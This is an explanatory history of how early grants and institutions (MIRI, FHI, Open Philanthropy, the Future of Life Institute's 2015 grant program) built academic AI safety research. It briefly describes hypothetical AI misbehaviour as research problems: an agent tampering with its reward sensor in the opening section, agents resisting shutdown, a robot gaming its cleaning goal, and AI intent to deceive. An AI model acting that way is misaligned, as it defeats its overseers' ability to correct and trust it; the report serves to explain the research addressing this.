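# Early grants and institutions that built academic machine learning safety research, 2014 to 2018

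## AI safety research and its funding before 2015

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm, as distinct from making them more capable. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky illustrated one safety problem using a program that DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, built to play Atari video games. The program learned by reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding the outcomes of its actions, and its reward was the game score. Making it score higher is capability research. A much more capable successor, working outside a game, might get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward, and preventing that is safety research.

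In 2014 two small institutes did nearly all the work called AI safety, and donors paid for most of it. By 2018 university groups, company laboratories and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had their own safety programs within machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data.

### Accidents, misuse and structural risk

In AI safety, an accident is unintended harm from an AI system with a flawed design, objective or training. The usual example is a self-driving car that misreads the road and hits another vehicle. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system, such as by faking a voice for phishing calls. Structural risk is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and relations between actors. For example, if better data analysis let one state track another's missile submarines, the second state could no longer count on surviving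 a first strike. It would then have a reason to shoot first in a crisis, and a nuclear war could begin even though every AI system worked as designed and nobody misused one.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe set out this three-way division in *Thinking About Risks From AI* in February 2019, after the period this report covers. Until then, most analysts had spoken only of accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that these two categories focus attention on the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's carelessness or a user's malice, when the causes often lie further back. Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look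 bad beside its competitors. Commercial pressure therefore helped cause the accident. Anyone who sorts research projects by type of risk has to decide how far back to trace the cause.

The border between accident and misuse is also disputed. In a later discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant understood the complaint to be that negligent harm falls between the two categories. Rohin Shah replied that people do blame the maker when a product has an accident, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX. Under the definition above, negligent but unintended harm is an accident, whoever is at fault.

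Funders in 2015 and 2016 used a rougher scheme. Karnofsky was then leading Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and now called Coefficient Giving. He defined misuse and accident much as above and grouped the remainder under "other risks", with job losses from automation as the main example. He expected Open Philanthropy to give these other risks less attention because he thought they would probably come gradually, do less extreme damage and already have more people working on them.

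### Tractability, field-building and counterfactual effect

Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and Karnofsky called tractability his biggest reservation about AI risk. A problem is tractable if a competent team can expect visible progress on it within a normal grant period. Getting an image classifier to flag pictures unlike any in its training data meets that standard, because a team can build a detector, run it on unfamiliar pictures and count the misses, whereas writing down everything that people value in a form that a machine could safely maximize does not. For a long time Karnofsky had given weight to the argument that advanced AI would use methods so different from current ones that early technical work would be wasted. He changed his mind after he came to think there was at least a 10% chance of AI with effects on the scale of the industrial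 revolution within 20 years, and after conversations with researchers persuaded him that there were open technical problems worth working on whatever the date.

Field-building is spending meant to create a lasting community of researchers as well as particular results. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) divides it into convincing practitioners that a topic deserves study, showing that progress is possible, writing research agendas, setting up organizations and, with luck, steering money and interest toward them. One small example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s MIRIx program, which gave mathematicians and computer scientists time to study MIRI's open problems together. By early 2015, MIRIx had 14 active groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one workshop.

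The counterfactual effect of a grant is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. In August 2015 Open Philanthropy gave $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that was already running a grant competition with another donor's money, so that it could fund more of the proposals. Only the additional projects count toward the gift's effect, because the first donor would have paid for the others anyway. Even counting only those may overstate the effect, since some of the researchers might have found money elsewhere. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) also credits the gift with supporting the first formal request for proposals in the field, a benefit that is much harder to measure.

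### Two institutes

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. It worked on the mathematics of aligning a future superintelligent system with human interests. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) lists 14 technical papers and reports for the year, on subjects such as self-reference in agents that modify themselves, decision theory and "corrigibility", the problem of designing an agent that does not resist correction. The institute's full-time technical staff grew from one researcher to four between the start of 2014 and the spring of 2015.

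MIRI raised $1,237,557 in contributions in 2014. A summer matching campaign brought in about $400,000, half of it from three donors who included the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. A winter campaign raised about $200,000, half of it from Peter Thiel's foundation, which gave about $150,000 more separately. A one-day online fundraiser raised about $175,000, and the programmer Jed McCaleb gave about $105,000 in cryptocurrency. A handful of people thus kept the institute going, but money was not its tightest constraint that year. MIRI attributed the slow growth of its research program mostly to a shortage of staff to do recruiting, and it had begun the year with a list of open problems and very few people able to work on them.

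The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. Its first backer was James Martin, through the Oxford school named after him, which provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million from 2012 to 2014. The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for joint work on systemic risk in insurance, and private donors gave about £760,000 before 2016. FHI spent its first years largely on the ethics of human enhancement and took up AI later. It held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011, and hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

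Restricted funding also influenced FHI's early research agenda. Sandberg recalls that researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills and fit in with the academics around them. Outside faculty members on appointment panels also narrowed hiring, because they wanted candidates whose output they could recognize.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the two institutes together spent $1.75 million on AI safety in 2014, with $0.95 million for technical work and $0.80 million for strategy. Its estimate for technical safety work at universities and companies is zero. These estimates cover only people who saw themselves as working on the risks of superintelligent machines. They exclude computer scientists who studied verification or control for other reasons, though some of their results may have been just as useful. Open Philanthropy's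 *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a review from August 2015, gives a slightly higher figure of about $1 million a year for each institute, perhaps because it counts FHI's whole budget, including work unrelated to AI.

Both institutes concentrated on the loss of control over an advanced agent with the wrong objective, which is an accident in the sense defined above. They had this focus before any large donor wrote terms for a grant. Open Philanthropy observed in the same review that neither had focused much on governments' use of AI for weapons or social control, though it seemed potentially as important. Its adviser Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu, suggested that the strategic effects of AI on rival states might be among the most serious and least studied risks, and possibly among the hardest to address.

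### Why university groups stayed out

Machine learning careers in 2014 depended on making systems perform better, so professors had little to gain from working on AI safety. Karnofsky judged that the field gave researchers little incentive, "culturally and institutionally", to engage with the risks. He also thought that few staff at the safety organizations had substantial experience in mainstream AI research.

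Academic funders, as Sandberg puts it, prefer research that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in some discipline, and AI safety had none of these. Karnofsky had the impression that the government funders interested in it were heavily constrained. A new source of funding appeared at the end of 2014, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft paid for the start of a hundred-year Stanford study of AI's social effects. Its white paper named 18 research areas, two of which concerned the control of superintelligent systems, according to MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). Nobody had yet said when the study would fund work in those two areas.

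Many AI practitioners also doubted that AI safety had any real science in it, and the existing technical agenda did little to attract them. MIRI worked on problems in logic and decision theory that had little to do with deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which was then producing the field's best results. Researchers who took the risks seriously would have had to change specialty or invent problems that suited the methods they already used.

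### From a book to a pledge

In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, which he published in 2014. He argued that AI could advance very quickly from roughly human level to far greater intelligence, and that the result could be an extremely powerful agent with objectives at odds with human interests. In his best-known illustration, an AI that manages a factory is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips. The danger comes from competent pursuit of a badly chosen goal, and it exists even if the machine understands what its makers wanted.

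*Superintelligence* sold well, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk expressed similar worries in the press the year it came out. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) credits the growth of interest in AI safety in 2015 to the response to the book and to a Future of Life Institute conference that January.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, headed the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded in 2014. The conference took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with Tallinn among its funders. The organizers wanted people with reputations to protect to speak candidly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), no journalists attended and nobody could repeat a participant's remarks without permission. Sessions covered the economics of automation, the road to human-level AI, law and ethics, and whether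 an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. On the last topic, Bostrom, Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks, and Yudkowsky sat on a panel with Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind. Months earlier, the two groups had had few occasions to meet. Open Philanthropy had paused its own inquiry into the subject to wait for the conference, and sent people to attend.

An open letter followed on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, lists more than 70 researchers among the first signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives an eventual total of more than 8,000, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures of deep learning. The signatories asked for more research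 on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that the systems do what people want, and did not mention extinction. An attached document of research priorities covered economics, law, computer security and formal methods, with superintelligence as one item among many.

The text was so broad that it was easy to sign, which makes it hard to know what the signatures meant. Open Philanthropy saw a reason to invest either way. If the signatories did support research on loss of control, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously, and if they had signed without thinking about it, the people best placed to examine the risk were not examining it. Because this argument reaches the same conclusion in both cases, it reveals little about what the signatories believed. Still, their names made the subject respectable, and Musk cited those names.

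Elon Musk had attended the conference, and on 15 January he pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for a worldwide research program. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The pledge was nearly six times what the two institutes together had spent on the subject in 2014. CSER (2015) announced the same day that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy.

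### Main grants, teams and programs, 2014 to 2018

The sums for FHI from 2015 on are Sandberg's, and the team sizes for 2016 are rough estimates by AI Impacts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | MIRI raises $1,237,557 in contributions |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2–5 January 2015 | Future of Life Institute holds the Puerto Rico conference |
| 11 January 2015 | AI researchers publish the open letter |
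| 15 January 2015 | Musk pledges $10 million to the Future of Life Institute |
| First half of 2015 | Future of Life Institute calls for proposals, planning grants of about $6 million |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy adds $1,186,000 to the same program |
| 2015 | FHI researchers receive $1.8 million in the program's first round |
| December 2015 | Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI as a nonprofit AI laboratory |
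| June 2016 | Researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley release "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| 2016 | Stuart Russell opens the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley with a grant from Open Philanthropy |
| 2016 | DARPA announces its Explainable AI program |
| End of 2016 | DeepMind has the equivalent of 3 to 4 full-time safety researchers; OpenAI and Google Brain have 0.5 to 1.5 |
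| 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants £1.6 million to FHI |
| 2017 | FHI starts its Governance of AI Program |
| 2017 | DARPA announces its Assured Autonomy program |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy grants £13.3 million to FHI |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy names its first AI Fellows |

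## The terms of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for proposals

On 22 January 2015, a week after Musk's pledge, the Future of Life Institute opened a grant competition with a request for proposals (RFP), a public call in which a funder states what it will pay for and how it will judge applications. The web page that preserves the text, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), is dated 6 December 2015, but the first deadline in it is 1 March 2015, and the institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) confirms the January release. The institute expected to award about $6 million of Musk's $10 million in this first competition and to focus later ones on whichever areas had gone best. In the preamble, which was blunter than the open letter, the institute warned that creating AI at or above human level would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

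Volunteers ran the institute at the time, according to a notice of the call in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computing researchers. They had a model in the Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi), a similar program in physics that Max Tegmark and the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre had led since 2006. Mladiinfo's *Call for Proposals, Physics of Information* advertised an earlier FQXi competition, with a January 2013 deadline, for "researchers and outreach specialists" at academic and other nonprofit institutions. The Future of Life Institute used the same phrase two years later. It also asked for the same first submission that TRDF's *Foundational Questions Institute (FQXi)* lists for the physics competition: a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV. Reusing these terms probably helped a small group open a $6 million competition quickly.

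### Grant sizes and allowable costs

Project grants ran from about $100,000 to $500,000 and funded a small group working on one focused problem for up to three years. The money could pay for students, postdocs, a professor's summer salary or release from teaching, travel, workshops and a modest amount of equipment. *An International Request for Proposals*, the Future of Life Institute's page of answers to applicants' questions, ruled out capital-intensive equipment and computing facilities.

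These terms suited theory and small experiments, but a group that wanted to train very large neural networks had to find computing power elsewhere. The institute could instead have made two or three awards of several million dollars each, which would have paid for machines and long-term staff but reached far fewer newcomers. The stated range was only a guide. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported an award of just $49,310, and there was no formal maximum, although reviewers judged impact per dollar, so an inflated budget could get a proposal rejected.

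The institute offered larger grants, of about $500,000 to $1.5 million, for centers, but only for AI policy, including forecasting. A single grant at the top of that range would have taken a quarter of the first wave of funding. A center was to identify policies worth studying, from global treaties to rules inside one organization, and decide how to judge them, for example by whether compliance could be verified or whether they would stifle useful technology. Most of its work would then be comparing the policies, with detailed forecasts of how AI would develop under each.

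The restriction gave policy researchers a chance to build an institution when hardly any existed for their subject. Technical researchers could apply only for project grants, and the institute discouraged subawards to other groups under those grants. Technical safety did not get a university center until Open Philanthropy's grant to Berkeley in 2016. The restriction was less strict in practice, since FHI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk later won £1 million for policy and technical research together, according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015).

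The institute also capped overhead, the part of a grant that a university takes for buildings, administration and other shared expenses, at 15%. If a university normally adds 50% to a project's direct costs, a $230,000 grant pays for about $153,000 of research. With the 15% cap, it pays for $200,000. The cap puts more of the donor's money into research, but the university has to cover the remaining overhead from other income and may prefer that its staff apply elsewhere. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine, set no limit on overhead in a call with a February 2013 deadline, according to the archived notice.

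Some institutions cannot accept a low rate for indirect costs. The Moore Foundation warns in its *Call for ideas*, for a later physics competition, that national laboratories often cannot comply with its policy on these costs. The Future of Life Institute offered to help applicants whose institutions could not accept its rate find another organization to administer the grant. If the cap was too low, strong researchers would have dropped out between the short first proposal and the full one, once their universities had seen the budget.

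### The expected split of the money

The institute published a rough expectation of how it would divide the first wave among fields.

| Field | Expected share | Share of $6 million | Examples in the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 50% | $3 million | Verification, validity, security and control of AI systems |
| Policy | 20% | $1.2 million | Comparing AI policies; forecasting |
| Law, ethics and economics | 15% | $0.9 million | Liability, autonomous weapons, privacy, labor markets |
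| Education | 15% | $0.9 million | Summer schools for graduate students; short courses for journalists and policymakers |

The share for education was direct field-building. Researchers in law, ethics and economics could expect at most nine project grants between them, even if every grant was of the smallest usual size, which made the call less inviting for legal scholars.

These shares were not binding. The institute intended to adjust them to the number and quality of the applications, so a field with few established researchers could receive less than its expected share. Fixed quotas would have protected such fields, but the institute would have had to fund weak proposals if it received too few good ones. If it had published no split at all, lawyers and economists might have assumed the competition was for computer scientists and not applied.

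### The topical test

Reviewers first had to decide whether a proposal was "topical", meaning that it aimed to make AI more robust or more beneficial to society rather than pursuing the usual goal of making it more capable. A faster route planner for a delivery robot would fail this test, and a proof that the robot never enters a closed road would pass. A better pedestrian detector for a self-driving car is harder to classify, because it makes the car both more capable and safer.

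Among proposals that were on topic, the institute gave priority to research that would help keep AI robust and beneficial even if AI came to greatly surpass its capabilities at the time. Applicants could study advanced future AI directly, for instance by asking how to design a superintelligent agent that accepts being switched off, or work on near-term problems whose solutions were likely to be important first steps toward long-term ones. Hibbard (2015) forwarded a short version of the call to a mailing list under the title *Request for proposals*. In it, the institute suggested making machine learning systems easier to interpret, making high-confidence assertions about what AI systems will do, and ensuring that autonomous systems fail gracefully, all of which researchers could begin working on with the systems of 2015.

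The near-term clause let machine learning groups apply with methods they already knew, which mattered because so few people had experience studying advanced AI. The word "likely" was its weakness, because nobody in 2015 could check whether a result about a small system would hold for a far more capable one. Reviewers therefore had to judge the applicant's argument that it would.

The institute refused to fund proposals that recast an existing research program to fit the theme of the call, a practice it described as "fishing for money", and said that it would not renew any it had funded by mistake. The rule is hard to apply because an honest newcomer to the field also brings old methods and a new reason for using them. Limiting the competition to advanced AI would have made relabeling harder but excluded most machine learning researchers. Dropping the priority for advanced AI and treating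 all work on reliable AI alike would have spared reviewers from guessing at applicants' motives and brought the program closer to what government agencies already funded.

### The research priorities document

The institute referred applicants to the research priorities document attached to the open letter for topics. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, drafted it with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of FHI. Open Philanthropy notes that Dewey was also highly involved in administering the competition. In the version of 23 January 2015, which the institute published the day after the call, the short-term priorities cover economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The long-term priorities cover only computer science, under the same four headings as the short-term computer science priorities.

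Russell, Dewey and Tegmark defended long-term research by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. They argued that a non-negligible probability that AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks is enough to justify a modest investment. Unlike insurance, which pays out after a fire, research done decades early may turn out to be useless, so the comparison justifies the spending only if the research has some chance of helping.

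**Verification** means proving that a system satisfies stated requirements. The example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. Such a proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behavior satisfies requirements ψ". For ordinary software, φ describes a known machine, but a robot's designer knows its surroundings only in part, and learning makes the proof harder still. Learning theory offers guarantees that, with high probability, a system's error will stay below some bound, but they apply mostly to simplified settings and even there require impractically large amounts of data. The long-term problem is to verify AI systems that rewrite themselves. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a powerful formal system cannot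 be used in the obvious way to show that a similar successor is reliable.

**Validity** concerns unwanted behavior from a system that meets its formal requirements. In an example from Russell's textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again. A proof that the robot meets its requirement ψ may be correct, but ψ should have described a clean floor. Validity can also fail because the assumption φ is false in the real world. No proof can settle whether ψ is right, since nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against. The long-term topics include value alignment, which means making an AI system's objective match what people want; inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers someone's preferences from their behavior; and the decision theory that MIRI studied.

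**Security** means preventing unauthorized people from intentionally manipulating a system. It is the only computer science heading that deals mainly with deliberate harm. Applicants could, for example, use machine learning to detect network intrusions or analyze malware. In the long term, the heading extends to "containers" that would confine an AI system whose own behavior might be dangerous.

**Control** means keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running. In the near term, for example, engineers have to decide when and how an automated car should hand over to a human driver. In the long term, an agent with a task to finish has a reason to avoid being shut down, because it cannot finish the task afterward. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark judged work on corrigible systems, which would not resist shutdown, to be tractable and useful.

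The first two headings came with questions familiar to software engineers, "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" Specialists in formal methods and computer security could see their work in the list, even if they had never called it AI safety. The document has no computer science heading for harm that arises between several actors, such as an arms race, but its law and ethics section includes the question of whether autonomous weapons would make states less reluctant to fight. The version published in *AI Magazine* later in 2015, which the Future of Life Institute cites for its letter, also asks whether such weapons would become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists. Sorting topics by type of harm would have made any gap easier to see, but fewer computer scientists would have recognized their specialties.

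Applicants with more unusual ideas could consult a longer list, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, which the institute named as its most comprehensive. The survey draws on MIRI's technical agenda and includes brain emulation and the detection of an AI system's intent to deceive. One of its questions is whether an AI system with almost any final goal would try to control a region of space that grows steadily with time. It also covers numerical overflow errors in software libraries. A later agenda on extinction risk, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), treats many of its own directions as approaches to the broader priorities of 2015. This suggests that the original list was broad enough to stay relevant, though its breadth also gave reviewers little help in choosing.

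### Eight criteria for impact

After the topical test, reviewers rated each proposal by its expected positive impact per dollar. The institute listed eight factors:

1. intellectual merit, scientific rigor and originality;
2. a high product of the chance of success and the importance of success;
3. the likelihood of opening fruitful new lines of research;
4. feasibility in the time available;
5. the qualifications of the lead researcher and the team for the topic;
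6. the part that the grant could play in someone's career;
7. cost-effectiveness, with the emphasis on scientific return per dollar;
8. the potential to reach other researchers and the public.

The second factor is an expected-value calculation, so a project that is unlikely to succeed can still score well if its potential payoff is large. A project with a 10% chance of a result worth 50 units scores 5, the same as a project with a 50% chance of a result worth 10. Feasibility and qualifications favor the safer project. Because the institute gave the factors no weights, reviewers could follow the rules and still disagree about whether the payoff or the likelihood of finishing mattered more.

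The institute also told applicants that strong proposals would list the results expected after each year, such as papers, algorithms or software. It would renew multi-year grants based on annual reports, and it expected to cut some grants, end others and increase a few. This arrangement lets a funder move money away from stalled projects. It also puts researchers at a disadvantage if their work shows nothing for two years, and makes it harder to promise a student three years' salary. The alternative was to commit the whole sum at the start and accept that some of it would be wasted.

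FQXi (now spelled FQxI) has since tried a different method for grants of $1,000 to $15,000 to its own members. Staff remove ineligible or seriously flawed applications, and a lottery decides among the rest. According to FQxI, each applicant's chance is proportional to 1/(C + P/2), where C is the current request and P is the total of the applicant's previous wins. A first-time applicant who asks for $5,000 has twice the chance of one who asks for $10,000. The method favors small requests and saves reviewers' time, but it gives no advantage to the better of two sound proposals, and that would be hard to defend for a grant of $500,000.

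### Work that NSF and DARPA would not fund

The institute wanted to fund research that would otherwise not happen because it was speculative, long-term, noncommercial or outside the mainstream. It told applicants that a good candidate for its money would generally not be a good candidate for NSF, DARPA or corporate research, and vice versa. This guidance encouraged researchers to propose ideas they could not take elsewhere and discouraged them from seeking more money for work already under way.

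The condition was awkward for two of the four computer science headings, verification and security. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cited DARPA programs on high-assurance software and attack-resistant computers as examples of progress in those areas, and an applicant in either one had to explain what DARPA would leave out. NSF was also open to risky ideas. In 2013 it had added a review criterion for "Breakthrough Proposals" to its program on information and intelligent systems. The institute could have co-funded projects with such agencies, which would have brought in more money and more experienced administrators but made it harder to tell what its own grants had achieved.

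The wording came almost unchanged from FQXi, whose approach to funding had drawn objections in 2006. In a guest post that year on the physics blog Cosmic Variance, Aguirre argued that national funders prefer proven methods with a high probability of advancing science along known routes. A graduate student replied that young researchers avoided speculative questions mainly because they feared for their tenure, not because they lacked money, and that no grant would change that. Another reader thought some of FQXi's "unconventional" examples were mainstream. Aguirre conceded that a grant could not remove the career risk but thought the recognition might help. The same problem applied to AI safety, where careers depended on making systems perform better, and the sixth of the eight factors only partly addressed it.

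### Eligibility and the two-stage application

Anyone from any country could lead a project, even without academic credentials, although reviewers would consider qualifications. The institute encouraged independent researchers and people in industry to apply, and it did not require earlier publications on the topic. Applicants did need an institution by the full proposal stage, because the money legally had to go to a nonprofit or to an organization willing to administer the grant. Requiring a university post from the start would have reduced the number of weak applications, but also excluded some of the few people who had already worked on the subject outside universities.

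In the first stage, applicants had to submit only the short summary, a budget description of at most 200 words and a CV by 1 March. Applicants for center grants could write up to 1,000 words. Only invited applicants had to write a full proposal, of up to 15 pages for projects and 20 for centers, by 17 May. This let researchers from other fields try an idea with little work, but gave reviewers more to read. Applicants had less than six weeks between the release of the call and the first deadline, yet the Future of Life Institute (2015) reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million.

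## How the 2015 program chose 37 projects

By 30 March 2015, four weeks after the first deadline, reviewers had read about 300 short proposals, and the Future of Life Institute had invited roughly the strongest quarter of the applicants, about 75, to write full ones. The institute kept the reviewers' names secret, as science funders usually do. According to its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), the outside experts in this first round were mostly professors, with some from industry, and worked in AI, law and economics.

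Outside experts then reviewed the full proposals in confidence. In late June a panel of scientists met to rank the proposals and decide the awards, and it could adjust budgets. The panel ranked all fields together, so it had to compare a proof about robot software with a study of liability law. On 1 July the Future of Life Institute named 37 teams that it had "recommended for funding" (*And the winners are*, 2015). It could only recommend them because the grants came from a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which paid the teams on the institute's advice.

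About 12% of applicants won a grant, as did about half of those who reached the second round. Google funded 113 of 805 proposals (14%) in its own open competition that summer (Johnson, 2015, *Google Faculty Research Awards*), so the new program was about as selective as an established one.

The program funded a smaller share of the money requested than of the applications submitted. The Future of Life Institute's *Making a Difference* (2016), its annual report for 2015, lists every award, for a total of $6,704,830. That is 6.7% of the $100 million the institute first said applicants had requested, or 6.4% of the $105 million given in the annual report. The average applicant asked for more than $330,000, and the average award was about $181,000. The institute has also published totals of $7.1 million and $6.5 million for the same 37 awards. All the sums below come from the itemized list.

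### Open Philanthropy's part in the selection

Open Philanthropy had followed the competition since its announcement, thinking it might add money if good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Howie Lempel, its program officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei. Amodei was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, working researchers whom it asked to judge proposals and grantees. He also joined the review panel.

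According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Amodei argued for sending 11 proposals to the second round, and 10 of them advanced. Open Philanthropy believes, but is not certain, that those 10 would not have advanced otherwise. The panel funded four of them and rejected four. The other two either were rejected by the panel or had already withdrawn.

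Four successes in 10 is close to the rate for all finalists. This suggests that the first round, which was based on short summaries, nearly eliminated some proposals that were as good as those that passed easily. But the evidence is weak, because the sample is small and Amodei was on the panel.

Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute it planned to give at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the panel meeting in late June and focused on the proposals its decision would affect. They settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal in the group the panel considered strongest.

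The extra money also solved a problem with Musk's gift. According to GiveWell, the charity evaluator that had helped create Open Philanthropy, the institute had to spend his $6 million over three years, at $2 million a year. If $500,000 of the first year's money went to projects that ended after 12 months, the institute would have $500,000 left over in each of the next two years, and $1 million of the gift would go unused. Open Philanthropy's money could pay for shorter projects. Lempel also helped restructure budgets so that some short projects received their money over a longer period, and Open Philanthropy thinks that about ten projects would probably have lost some value without this work.

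About eight of the 37 projects were below the cutoff when Open Philanthropy decided to give. This fits the size of its grant, since eight average project grants cost about $1.19 million. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought the program was very unlikely to have funded these projects without its gift. By 2017 it was less sure, because the panel might have paid for some of them by cutting other teams' budgets, in which case part of the gift's effect was to make other grants larger.

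The institute's roles conflicted because it was raising money from Open Philanthropy while advising it on the proposals. Before the second round, it gave Open Philanthropy an estimate, based on a poll of reviewers, of how many proposals were high quality. Lempel and his colleagues had the full proposals, and when they read them they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. A donor who saw only the estimate might have promised too much money.

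### Complaints about overhead, reviewers and budgets

Applicants complained to Open Philanthropy's technical advisors during the competition, and Lempel passed the complaints on to the institute. The call capped indirect costs (university overhead) at 15%, and some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate the cap with their universities. Others found it unclear what kinds of research were eligible.

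Applicants also worried about who sat on the review panel, though Open Philanthropy does not record their exact objection. The field was so small that personal ties were hard to avoid. Dewey, who helped run the competition, worked at FHI, and FHI's director led the proposal that won the largest award. GiveWell disclosed that five applicants were or had been associated with FHI, and that another was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several of its staff.

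In 2015, Open Philanthropy judged that the panel had favored neither mainstream academia nor the existing safety groups. It later counted eight grants to people or organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, and thought these recipients would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects anyway. If the institute had published the reviewers' names after the awards, outsiders could have checked for conflicts of interest, but reviewers might have been less candid.

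The third complaint was about money. The institute told finalists by email that it had decided to lower the average grant so that it could fund more projects. It expected "a much higher success rate for $250k projects than for $500k projects", and a further significant increase at $100,000. It argued that low overhead made its dollars go further than federal ones, and that a small grant could lead to a follow-up. The results fit this advice, with a median of about $130,000 and a maximum of $342,727 among the 32 project grants. Ten were below $100,000, the bottom of the range in the call.

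Smaller grants brought more teams into the field but left each with little money. Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, and Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it would expect a single graduate student to cost more.

Between the rounds, some applicants from leading institutions withdrew proposals that Open Philanthropy considered strong. Open Philanthropy suspected that budget pressure had contributed to the withdrawals, and that this might help explain why few winning projects focused on deep learning. Only two awards were mainly for deep learning, totaling $141,642, or 2% of the money. However, Open Philanthropy never discussed the withdrawals with the applicants. The call for proposals also excluded funding for computing facilities, which could have deterred the same people.

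### Six contrasting awards

The only center grant gave Nick Bostrom $1.5 million, 22% of all the money, for a joint Oxford and Cambridge policy center. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes the center's goal as having policies ready for governments and industry leaders before AI systems exceeded human abilities in most fields. The applicants argued that policy for earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come after the technology was in use, and that some safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to carry out. Their plan was hard to test because the AI systems it was meant for did not exist.

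Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 to build simplified mathematical models of advanced agents. The project aimed to model corrigible agents better and to work on "ontology identification", the problem of finding what a goal refers to inside an agent's own model of the world. For example, an agent told to protect a tree may represent the world only as particles, so it needs a way to pick out the tree. MIRI compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's derivation of the rocket equation in 1903, long before anyone could build a space rocket.

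The panel also funded a critic of this approach, Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, who argued that mathematical proofs about self-improving machines rest on unrealistic assumptions and run into paradoxes. He received $196,650 to study systems that change themselves in small, reversible steps and keep only the changes that experience supports.

Thomas Dietterich's project at Oregon State University was much closer to existing machine learning. It received $200,000 to make systems behave safely in situations their designers had not anticipated. His team planned to combine anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike earlier ones, with a statistical method for deciding how far to trust a prediction. When planning, the system would first rule out actions that might be unsafe, then choose the most useful of the rest, and it would ask people for help. The problem was tractable because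 the team could start testing detectors immediately.

Stuart Russell won the largest project grant, $342,727, a year before he opened his center at Berkeley. He proposed to extend inverse reinforcement learning, which infers preferences from behavior, to a cooperative game between a person and a machine. The machine would have to allow for human limitations, because if it assumed that people always achieve what they want, it would conclude from their failure to cure cancer that they do not care about curing it.

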